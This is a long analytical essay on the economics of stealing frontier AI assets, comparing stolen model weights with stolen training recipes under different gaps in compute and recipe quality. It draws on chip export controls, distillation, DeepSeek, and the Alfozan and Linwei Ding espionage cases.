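A criminal case from October 2026 is even weaker evidence. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, after the company found a recording device in a meeting room. He was charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

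ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain why he might have wanted the recordings. In a later filing, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors left open whether he meant to help his own business, a foreign government or both.

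None of this has been through a trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting, the defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was over. On 24 November the judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

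A microphone can pick up talk of a training method or a product plan but not a terabyte of weights, so if the prosecutors' suspicions were right, the target would have been know-how of some kind. The allegations don't involve a rival lab, so the case isn't evidence of what compute-rich labs want from each other.

### When the rival is only months behind

In asking for the dismissal, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company "does not need or want anyone's trade secrets". They were defending a client, but there is a serious argument for the claim. Brundage, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. Staff also move constantly between companies and take secrets with them. If so, the recipe gap between leading labs may be small, and stealing a recipe may not be worth the trouble.

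California law makes this more likely. Tishler explains that the state, where many of these companies are based, doesn't let an employer sue merely because a former employee will inevitably use what they know in a similar job. A lab can hire a competitor's researchers and benefit from their experience, as long as it doesn't acquire or use trade secrets.

The table shows the effect of different recipe gaps. The victim again trained its model on 100 units of compute, so stolen weights stop helping once the thief has 100 units times the gap. The last column uses the recent growth rate of effective compute, about fifteenfold a year.

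| Recipe gap | Compute from which weights add nothing | Rival with 150 units: gain from recipe | Rival with 150 units: gain from weights | How far behind a rival with 100 units is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 units | 1.2 times | none | less than a month |
| 2 | 200 units | 2 times | 1.3 times | three months |
| 4 | 400 units | 4 times | 2.7 times | six months |

With a gap of 1.2, the objection is right. A rival with equal compute is less than a month behind, and it needs about three months to train a model with the stolen recipe. By then it would probably have caught up with the victim's current model anyway. The recipe could still cut the cost of a run by a sixth, or roughly $170 million on a run costing $1 billion. But to save that money, a large company would risk damage to its reputation, an injunction against its main product and criminal charges against its staff.

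A gap of 1.2 also makes stolen weights less valuable, since they add nothing for a rival with only 20% more compute than the victim used. The objection therefore makes both thefts less attractive and doesn't give the compute-rich rival a reason to prefer weights.

At a gap of 2 or 4, the recipe is worth having, and both gaps are compatible with labs being only months apart. The distance between two labs' models is a poor measure of what one could learn from the other, because a rival can be behind despite having more compute. If it has twice the victim's compute and is still three months behind, the recipe gap is about 4, because its extra compute makes up for a factor of 2. Something similar may have been true of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had much less compute. If their models were about level, as Brundage's remark suggests, Anthropic must have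 had the better recipe, by about the same factor as OpenAI had more compute.

The gap can also understate what a rival would gain from the victim's recipes, because each lab may have methods the other lacks. Suppose the methods only the victim has are worth a factor of 2, and those only the rival has are worth a factor of 1.67. The gap is then 2 ÷ 1.67, or 1.2, but the rival would gain a factor of 2 by adding the victim's methods to its own, if the two sets work together.

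The improvements may not work together perfectly. In small runs by Gundlach and colleagues, combined improvements gave about two-thirds of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce the factor of 2 to about 1.6. Even so, the rival would get more from the recipe than from the weights with as little as 75 units of compute. In the simple formula, the two thefts are worth the same at 100 units. Nobody outside the labs knows how much their private methods differ, but they should differ less the more often researchers change jobs.

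The objection therefore holds for labs that are close in compute and quality and hire from the same circle of people. It is much weaker for a rival that has plenty of chips but hires from elsewhere, such as a cloud company new to large models or a state that can't recruit from the leading labs. Such a rival might be several years behind in its recipes, and it would gain the most from stealing better ones.

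The small gap also makes a theft easier to hide. A rival that applied a fourfold better recipe would make six months of progress at once, and the victim might notice, as WeRide did. A 1.2-fold improvement would not stand out among ordinary releases, so the theft would be easier to deny, but the rival would also gain less from it.

### A model that nobody else can use

A rival with plenty of compute may still want the weights of a model that the victim has finished but not released. Once a model is on sale, the rival can pay to use it, study its answers and perhaps train on them (distillation). Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. Even if DeepSeek trained R1 partly on answers from OpenAI's o1, R1 did less well than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. But distillation still has some benefit, and a rival can't distill a model that only the victim's staff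 can use.

Time also matters more to a rival with equal or greater compute. If it wants to be first, the three months of training that a stolen recipe requires set it back about as much as a recipe gap of 2, because the effective compute behind leading models roughly doubles in that time. Stolen weights avoid this delay, and if the model can speed up AI research, the rival's researchers can start using it at once.

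The victim may also have used unusually many chips to train the unreleased model. The comparison depends on the compute used in that one run, which a lab can increase without having more chips than its rival. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a lab in that position could triple the size of one run by cutting back on experiments. If the victim had used 300 units of compute for a run and the rival could spare only 100, the weights would be worth three times as much as the recipe, even though the two companies had the same number of chips.

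The victim would be unlikely to recognize its stolen model, because the rival would not be selling it and the victim would have no way to send it the secret phrase. The rival's own staff are a bigger risk, since some of them will sooner or later work for the victim. They could also reveal a stolen method, but managers can pass off a method as the company's own research much more easily than they can explain a finished model that nobody in the company remembers training.

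## How chip export controls change what a state wants to steal

A foreign government's export controls limit the chips a state can buy, while a leading AI company is limited only by money and supply. This changes what the state would gain from a theft. The main example is China, which has faced American limits on advanced AI chips since October 2022.

### The controls in December 2026

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, the memory they need and the machines used to make them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data, including a model's weights, fast enough to keep it busy. A country with the best chipmaking machines could make its own chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is limited to 5- to 7-nanometre-class manufacturing processes, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia uses newer ones.

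The United States loosened its rules on chip exports in January 2026. Until then, officials presumed that they would refuse any application to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. To qualify, a chip must fall below limits on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads its memory. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to American customers. Officials still presume that they will refuse applications to sell faster chips.

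Few of the licensed chips seem to have reached China. House committee records list licences approved between December 2025 and May 2026 for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China also controls imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

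Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which the controls on shipments did not cover. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant volumes of compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. The limit on overseas data centres applies only to "significant" compute, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, so small rentals can presumably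 continue.

The issue became urgent partly because investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. One case is weak evidence of how many chips get through in total.

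Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, have officials track chips after their sale, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

### How far behind China's compute is

China's total compute is hard to estimate because smuggled and rented chips are hard to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials can't know how China uses American compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

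Chip production is easier to compare. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make it. Nvidia's chips also provide nearly 3 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory in 2026, rising to 9 times in 2028. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's chips provide roughly 200 times as much compute in total as Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly estimates that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

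The gap in the compute that Chinese developers can use is much smaller, because Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker and Chinese companies also own and rent many Nvidia chips. The AI 2027 scenario guessed that American companies would have seven times as much compute as Chinese companies by August 2027. But the gap between individual sites is large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, which is about as much compute as Horinger has every four days.

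Grok 4's final training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, these figures imply that a run of that size would take roughly eight months on Horinger and 17 days on Colossus 2. Eight months is just under the nine months that Epoch AI considers a sensible limit. The software for Chinese chips also makes training harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, when they can get them.

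American policy could change these numbers quickly. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so if all 879,000 licensed chips were H200s and reached China, they would add as much peak compute as almost eleven Horingers. CFR calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

### Fewer chips for training

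To see how export controls change the value of a theft, consider the example in which the victim trained its model on 100 units of compute with a recipe four times as efficient as the thief's. Suppose a state's main AI lab has 10 units under export controls and would have had 80 without them.

| State's compute | Own recipe | Stolen recipe | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units (no controls) | 80 | 320 | 400 |
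| 10 units (controls) | 10 | 40 | 400 |

Without export controls, stolen weights are worth 1.25 times as much effective compute as a stolen recipe, a small enough difference that a state might well prefer the recipe because it stays useful longer. Export controls raise that ratio to ten.

The free model that anyone can download has an effective compute of 200. With 80 units of compute, the stolen recipe produces a model 1.6 times as good as the free one, but with 10 units it produces one only a fifth as good. The controls have made pretraining know-how useless to the lab, at least until it gets more chips, but they haven't reduced the quality of the stolen model. This effect dominates for a state that has too little compute for training but enough to run models, so such a state should want weights.

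### When scarcity favours recipes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen techniques could "potentially offset hardware disadvantages", which suggests the opposite, that a state short of chips should want training recipes most.

Export controls make a stolen training recipe more valuable to a state that wants a model of a given quality and can still buy enough compute at a higher price. Suppose the model needs an effective compute of 80, and each unit of compute counts as one with the state's own recipe and four with the stolen one. The state then needs 20 units instead of 80, so the theft saves it 60. If controls double the price of compute, because chips come through smugglers or rented data centres in other countries, those 60 units are worth twice as much, and so is the recipe. But if the state can't get more than 10 units at any price, the stolen recipe gives it an effective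 compute of only 40, and it can't train the model.

Mild controls can therefore make a state want training recipes more, while severe controls leave it with too little compute to use them for the same purpose. One state can experience both effects if it starts with enough compute and the limits later tighten.

A stolen recipe also makes up for only some of the missing chips. If a state had to rely entirely on Huawei's chips while the victim used Nvidia's, the victim could have 200 times as much computing power. A recipe 50 times as efficient as the state's own would still leave a fourfold gap. Magic reported a gain of that size over DeepSeek's open model.

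Scarcity makes a better recipe more valuable only if the first few doublings matter most, for example because the state has a few urgent tasks and many less important ones. Under the logarithmic assumption, a fourfold better recipe is worth as much to the state at 80 units of compute as at 10.

### Too few chips to run a stolen model

The controls also limit inference, partly by capping memory bandwidth. The cap matters more for running a large model than for most training, because the chips have to read all the weights for every token.

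Under the ceiling, a state can still run a large model on a small scale. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes and reads 4,800 gigabytes a second. Eight of them, the usual number in a server, can hold the 500 gigabytes of weights in a model like Kimi K2.6 and read them in about 13 milliseconds. That is more than fast enough for the 35 tokens a second each user needs, so a single server could probably serve dozens of analysts at once. Export controls would have to be almost perfect to keep a state from getting eight chips.

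If a state wants to run stolen weights on a large scale, as a public service or a workforce of AI agents, export controls reduce the weights' value roughly in proportion to the chips they deny the state. Toby Ord's argument about inference implies that this loss will grow if models use more compute for each task.

For a state short of chips, inference know-how may be worth more than either the weights or a pretraining recipe. Suppose the state has enough chips to finish 100 tasks a day with a free model. A stolen model that needed four times as much compute per task would finish only 25, and if each result were worth twice as much, the output would equal 50 of the free model's tasks. A stolen method that doubled the output of each chip would let the state finish 200 tasks with the free model. Speculative decoding can give nearly that much, but it is public, so the state would have to steal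 something better.

Stolen weights are still more useful than inference methods for tasks that the free model can't do at all. A state short of inference compute should therefore want weights for a few difficult tasks and inference methods for everything else.

China's own chips may leave it better placed to run models than to train them. Epoch AI's figures for 2028 put Huawei about 11 times behind Nvidia in memory and about 100 times behind in compute. Running models depends heavily on memory, while training depends more on arithmetic speed. The comparison is crude, because inference also needs arithmetic and depends on the speed of the memory as well as the amount. But it fits reports that Chinese chips do well at inference and struggle with training. Being better placed to run models would give China more reason to steal weights than training recipes.

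### Putting the chips in one project

A government can undo some of the effect of controls by pooling the country's chips. Suppose the country has eight labs with 10 units of compute each. To any one lab, stolen weights are worth ten times as much effective compute as a stolen recipe. If the government pools their chips into one project with 80 units, the weights are worth only 1.25 times as much as the recipe.

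The stolen recipe then becomes more valuable as the project's compute grows. If that compute doubles within a year, the recipe gives the project an effective compute of 640, while the stolen model stays at 400. The pooled project soon gets more from the recipe even if the controls keep the country's compute from growing as fast as the victim's. For a state that pools its chips, pooling can therefore outweigh the effect of the controls, making recipes nearly as attractive as weights at first and more attractive later.

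In practice, China can pool less compute for a training run than its total suggests. Its compute is a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips in many places, some of them abroad. One training run can't easily use them all, though they can all run copies of a stolen model. Pooling chips for training also takes them away from companies and ministries, some of which will want to run models themselves.

In AI 2027's scenario, China steals weights even though it has pooled almost all its AI compute in DeepCent. DeepCent's compute is close enough to the American leader's that the weights are worth only twice as much effective compute as the recipe. China wants the weights mainly because the stolen model can do research immediately, and a state that expects an intelligence explosion would be in a hurry.

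### What is easier to take

A state that values weights more may still steal recipes first, because they are easier to take. AI 2027's security forecast estimates that a leading lab produces about a kilobyte of useful secrets a month, while its weights take up terabytes. A year's secrets would fill about four pages. That estimate fits short ideas better than working code, but a training pipeline with 50,000 lines of code would still take up only a couple of megabytes, and a terabyte is about half a million times larger.

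Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to protect. The experts they consulted considered leaks through people and poor procedures highly feasible for every kind of adversary, from weakest to strongest. The researchers add that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth of their five security levels and its know-how only at the second, if it thinks a thief is more likely to want the weights. But a state facing such a lab would have a reason to steal the know-how.

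The state with 10 units would have 40 times its own effective compute with the weights and four times with the recipe. If it values each doubling equally, the weights are worth about 2.7 times as much as the recipe, so it should try for the recipe first if that theft is more than 2.7 times as likely to succeed. If it values effective compute in direct proportion, the weights add 390 units and the recipe adds 30, so stealing the recipe would have to be more than 13 times as likely to succeed. Either ratio is possible if a lab guards its weights much better than its recipe.

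A state's priorities change if it can download a good model. A pretraining recipe that only produces something worse than the free model has no immediate value, however easy it is to steal. The state might still take it for later use, or take post-training methods that it can apply to the free model now. A state with a large intelligence service may attempt both easy and hard thefts, so what it steals first is weak evidence of what it values most.

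### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented theft of AI secrets connected to China involved neither weights nor a training recipe in the narrow sense. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

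The files described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips and its systems of graphics chips, the software that lets chips communicate and coordinates thousands of them, and a network card for fast connections. This kind of know-how lets a thief use more compute, but doesn't make its training recipe more efficient. Prosecutors said some of the chip designs were meant to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia. Such designs would also be useful to a country that can't buy enough Nvidia chips.

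Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China get computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". He started copying files in May 2022, five months before the United States introduced its broad controls on AI chips, so the controls can't have been his original reason, even though the application sounds like a direct response to them.

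The case also shows little about what the Chinese government wanted. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the government. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. Ding's lawyers had also pointed out that the jury found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026).

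Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The State Department later sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Most plausibly, he took what he had access to and hoped to build a company on it.

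### Distillation as a partial substitute for weights

Chinese developers can get some of the value of American weights much more cheaply by distilling models that are on sale. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's open models.

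Distillation suits a developer with few chips because the American company runs the large model on its own hardware. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a team can train on a good answer as often as it likes. The resulting model is usually smaller and therefore cheaper to run.

The developer saves some compute because the American company generates the answers, but it saves much more by not having to train a model that can write such answers. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting 13 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers had 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens. On Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, one rack of Nvidia's latest chips could generate that many in about 18 hours, or in three days if Claude needs four times as much compute per token.

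A thief with the weights could therefore produce the same training data in a few days, and then produce more on any subject it liked. It could also see the probability the model gives each possible next word, which usually teaches a student model more than the finished answer does. Distilling the model through an account gives a limited sample of what it can do, and the seller can close the account.

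Developers still need their own compute to get the largest gains. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point for later training. The largest gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and the model's many attempts at these problems take a lot of inference on the developer's own chips. The researcher suspects that Chinese labs distil because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write examples, and that they could hire Chinese experts if they had to.

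In September 2026 American officials publicly accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. AsiaOne quotes a US official familiar with talks in Chengdu in July as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors.

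The evidence supports the smaller claim better. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster in one area, but that the effect of the cases Anthropic described was probably very mixed. Much distillation consists of using a strong model to clean up existing data, which several companies' models could do. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that several other factors, some of them legitimate, matter at least as much. Chinese researchers are innovative, and American companies are also exposed to intruders and insiders.

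Distillation lowers the value of stolen weights, because a thief can already get part of the benefit from any model on sale. It also undermines the protection that labs have built around their weights, as CNAS warned in June, since it doesn't require access to them. If American companies managed to stop distillation, Chinese developers would have to rely more on free models, and stealing weights would become more attractive. Distillation doesn't help a state that wants a model the lab hasn't released, so the weights of unreleased models keep their full value.

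### Two readings of DeepSeek

People who think good recipes can overcome export controls usually cite DeepSeek, whose V3 model rivalled American models after training on the H800, a chip Nvidia made to comply with the first American controls. They think a shortage of good chips pushed DeepSeek's researchers to find better methods.

Some of those methods look like responses to scarcity. Epoch AI mentions two, MLA and GRPO, and argues that a lack of compute can push labs to try risky ideas that save a lot of it. MLA compresses the notes that a model keeps about earlier text to save memory. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need a second network to judge how well the model is doing.

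DeepSeek may instead have done well because it had a lot of chips. Its famous $5.6 million figure covers only V3's final training run and, as DeepSeek said, leaves out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion, though that is the cost of owning chips for years rather than using them for a single run. Still, a state couldn't copy DeepSeek's success with $5.6 million. The company also had trouble training on Huawei's chips. American officials accuse it of distilling American models, so part of its apparent efficiency may have come from the outputs of better-funded labs.

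Both readings are partly right, since DeepSeek found real savings and needed a lot of hardware to find and use them. Neither supports the idea that a state with very few chips could do the same with a stolen recipe.

If export controls push Chinese labs such as DeepSeek to invent efficient methods, those labs have less to gain from stealing recipes. Suppose the lab with 10 units improves its own recipe until the victim's is only 1.5 times as efficient, instead of four times. A stolen recipe then multiplies its effective compute by 1.5, while stolen weights multiply it by 15. As a compute-poor country's researchers develop better recipes, the country needs other people's recipes less, and more of its remaining disadvantage comes from chips.

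DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could use them too. Epoch AI points out that if a method helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

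## Whether stealing recipes cancels a compute lead

A compute lead is an advantage in AI that comes from having more compute than a rival. The leader often has better training recipes too, and the two advantages multiply. If the leader has 10 times the compute and its recipes are 3 times as efficient, it has 30 times the rival's effective compute. A rival that steals the recipes cuts this to 10 times. On this arithmetic, the theft cancels the recipe lead and leaves the compute lead unchanged.

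People still disagree about how much such a theft would matter, partly because they mean different things by a lead.

### Three meanings of a lead

A lead can mean the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the rival's, or the number of months until the rival has a model as good as the leader's current one. It can also mean being the first to reach an important capability, such as AI that does AI research by itself.

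In the example, the theft cuts the ratio by two-thirds, from 30 to 10, but it cuts the time lead by only a third, from about 15 months to 10 at recent rates of progress. The rival still reaches every capability after the leader does.

A company that sells access to its models cares a good deal about the compute ratio, while a government that wants to prepare its defences before dangerous capabilities spread cares about how many months the lead lasts. If the capability can win a war or start an intelligence explosion, being first may matter more than the size of the lead by either measure.

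### Aschenbrenner's case for secrets

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that letting China take American labs' secrets would matter more than export controls on chips.

One premise is that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does. This is roughly right. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, with further gains from methods that get more out of a trained model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite almost the same rate, threefold. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so recipes would account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

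Aschenbrenner also argued that American labs would be years ahead in algorithms if they could keep their secrets. Until about 2022, researchers published nearly everything, so open models were good, and companies differed mostly in how much money and compute they had. The leading labs then stopped publishing. Since almost all progress at the frontier now happens inside them, Aschenbrenner expected the gaps between labs and between countries to grow much larger.

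At half an order of magnitude a year, a two-year lead in recipes is worth 10 times the compute and a four-year lead is worth 100 times. This is the basis for the claim that the secrets could be worth a cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

Aschenbrenner compared this with export controls, which might raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold. One year of recipe progress is worth as much, so a leak could undo the controls. This holds on those figures, but a threefold price rise understates the effect of the controls, which also limit how many good chips a Chinese lab can get. In 2026, an American leader has much more than three times the compute of a Chinese lab.

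Aschenbrenner also argued that labs were running out of text to train on, and that more compute would not get them past this "data wall". They would need a new method, perhaps one that let a model learn from its own attempts, as AlphaGo did. A rival without the method would be stuck, however many chips it had.

### What happens when both sides have the recipe

Pilz and colleagues modeled the opposite case in 2023, in which everyone benefits from better methods. In their model, performance depends on how much an actor invests in compute and how efficiently that investment becomes a trained model. Improved efficiency has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given investment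 buys a better model, which helps the biggest investors too.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and a new method triples the efficiency of both. The follower's effective compute goes from 10 to 30, and it gains every capability that requires between 10 and 30 units. The leader's goes from 100 to 300, and it gains capabilities that nobody had before. Both are better off, but the leader still has 10 times as much effective compute as the follower.

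The result requires equal access to the improvement. Pilz and colleagues recognise that large investors often develop their own methods and keep them private, which widens the gap. Stealing recipes gives the thief equal access, so their model describes the situation after a successful theft, in which the actor with more compute is still ahead.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, when it asked whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. It considered three ways: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because a method that helps both equally leaves the gap at tenfold. Epoch AI doubted that copying met this condition, because researchers take ideas in both directions when they change jobs, and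 the leaders read the papers that labs with less compute publish.

Training on a stronger model's outputs looked better, perhaps cutting the compute needed by several times, but the gains shrink as the model being trained gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, while models trained on its answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI's overall guess was that the labs with less compute could narrow a tenfold compute gap but probably not close it.

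Epoch AI had in mind copying through gossip, hiring and published clues. Wholesale theft is more lopsided, since the leader learns nothing from it. The argument about shared tricks therefore describes the lead that remains once the thief has the trick, and is little help in estimating how much the thief gains by stealing it.

Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Aschenbrenner asks how much a leader loses when its secrets leak, while Epoch AI asks whether copying is enough to catch up. If the leader is ahead by a factor of 10 in compute and a factor of 10 in recipes, the leak cuts its total lead from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, and the rival is still behind.

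Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI disagree about how much compute the rival will have. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to outbuild the United States. If the rival has as much compute as the leader, the lead consists only of better recipes, and stealing them erases it. If the rival has more, the theft puts it ahead. Epoch AI thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and quoted the head of the Chinese lab Zhipu as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

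### From ratios to months

The growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, which together raise effective compute about fifteenfold a year, turn a ratio into a length of time:

lead in months = 12 × log(ratio) ÷ log(15)

The formula assumes that the rival moves along the same path as the leader at the same speed, only later.

| Compute gap | Recipe gap | Lead before the theft | Lead after the theft |
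|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 10 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 100 | 31 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 10 | 15 months | 5 months |
| 1 | 10 | 10 months | none |

With a tenfold compute gap, the theft shortens the leader's lead by 5, 10 or 20 months, depending on how good its secrets were, but always leaves 10 months. The two rows that start at 15 months show that the total lead is a poor guide to the effect of a theft. A leader keeps most of its lead if it is ahead mainly because of its chips, but loses most of it if it is ahead mainly because of its methods.

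Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* says a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for making powerful AI safe, but warns that a lead of one to two months means a breakneck race. By the formula, one to two years corresponds to a ratio between 15 and 225, and one to two months to a ratio between about 1.25 and 1.6. A stolen recipe can shrink the lead from years to months only if the rival already has nearly as much compute as the leader.

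Even so, losing 10 or 20 months is serious. Pilz and colleagues point out that big investors will probably be the first to discover dangerous capabilities, and that society's defences depend on how long those capabilities take to reach others. Software companies, for instance, can use that time to fix flaws. On the numbers in the table, a theft could halve a 20-month head start without changing who was ahead.

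The estimates in months also depend on the rival's compute growing as fast as the leader's. If export controls or a lack of money limit that growth to threefold a year, the rival's effective compute grows ninefold a year with up-to-date recipes. It would then need about 13 months instead of 10 to increase its effective compute tenfold. If its compute did not grow, it would need 25 months.

Some estimates of progress in recipes are much higher than threefold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* calculated that the cost of reaching certain scores fell 16- to 26-fold a year. At those rates, a rival with a fixed tenth of the compute would match the leader's present model in about 8 to 10 months. The commenter thought figures like these overestimated catch-up progress.

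### One theft, standing access and stolen weights

A thief that breaks in once gets the recipes the lab has that day, then falls behind again as the lab finds new methods. A thief with a source inside the lab keeps getting the new methods, so its advantage over the one-time thief grows with time.

Suppose the rival normally learns the leader's methods a year late, when they become public. Because recipes become three times as efficient each year, this delay produces the recipe gap of 3 in the example. A single theft closes that gap, but the rival then gets nothing newer for a year, by which time the leader's recipe is three times as efficient as the stolen one. Stolen weights put the rival level with the leader on the first day, and the leader then pulls ahead at the normal speed until the rival can train a better model than the stolen one. The table gives the leader's lead in months, assuming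 a compute gap of 10 throughout and leaving out the time needed to train a model with new recipes.

| Time since the theft | No theft | One theft of recipes | Standing access to recipes | One theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 months | 15 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 months | 15 | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 months | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

A single theft of weights helps a thief more than standing access to recipes for the first 10 months, and after that standing access helps more. A thief that could take new weights every six months would never fall more than six months behind, provided it had enough chips to run the models. A single theft of recipes is the weakest of the three here, but only because the recipe gap is small. The leader would need 25 months to rebuild a gap of 10, and more than four years to rebuild a gap of 100. These estimates assume the thief discovers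 nothing in the meantime, and so underestimate any thief with good researchers.

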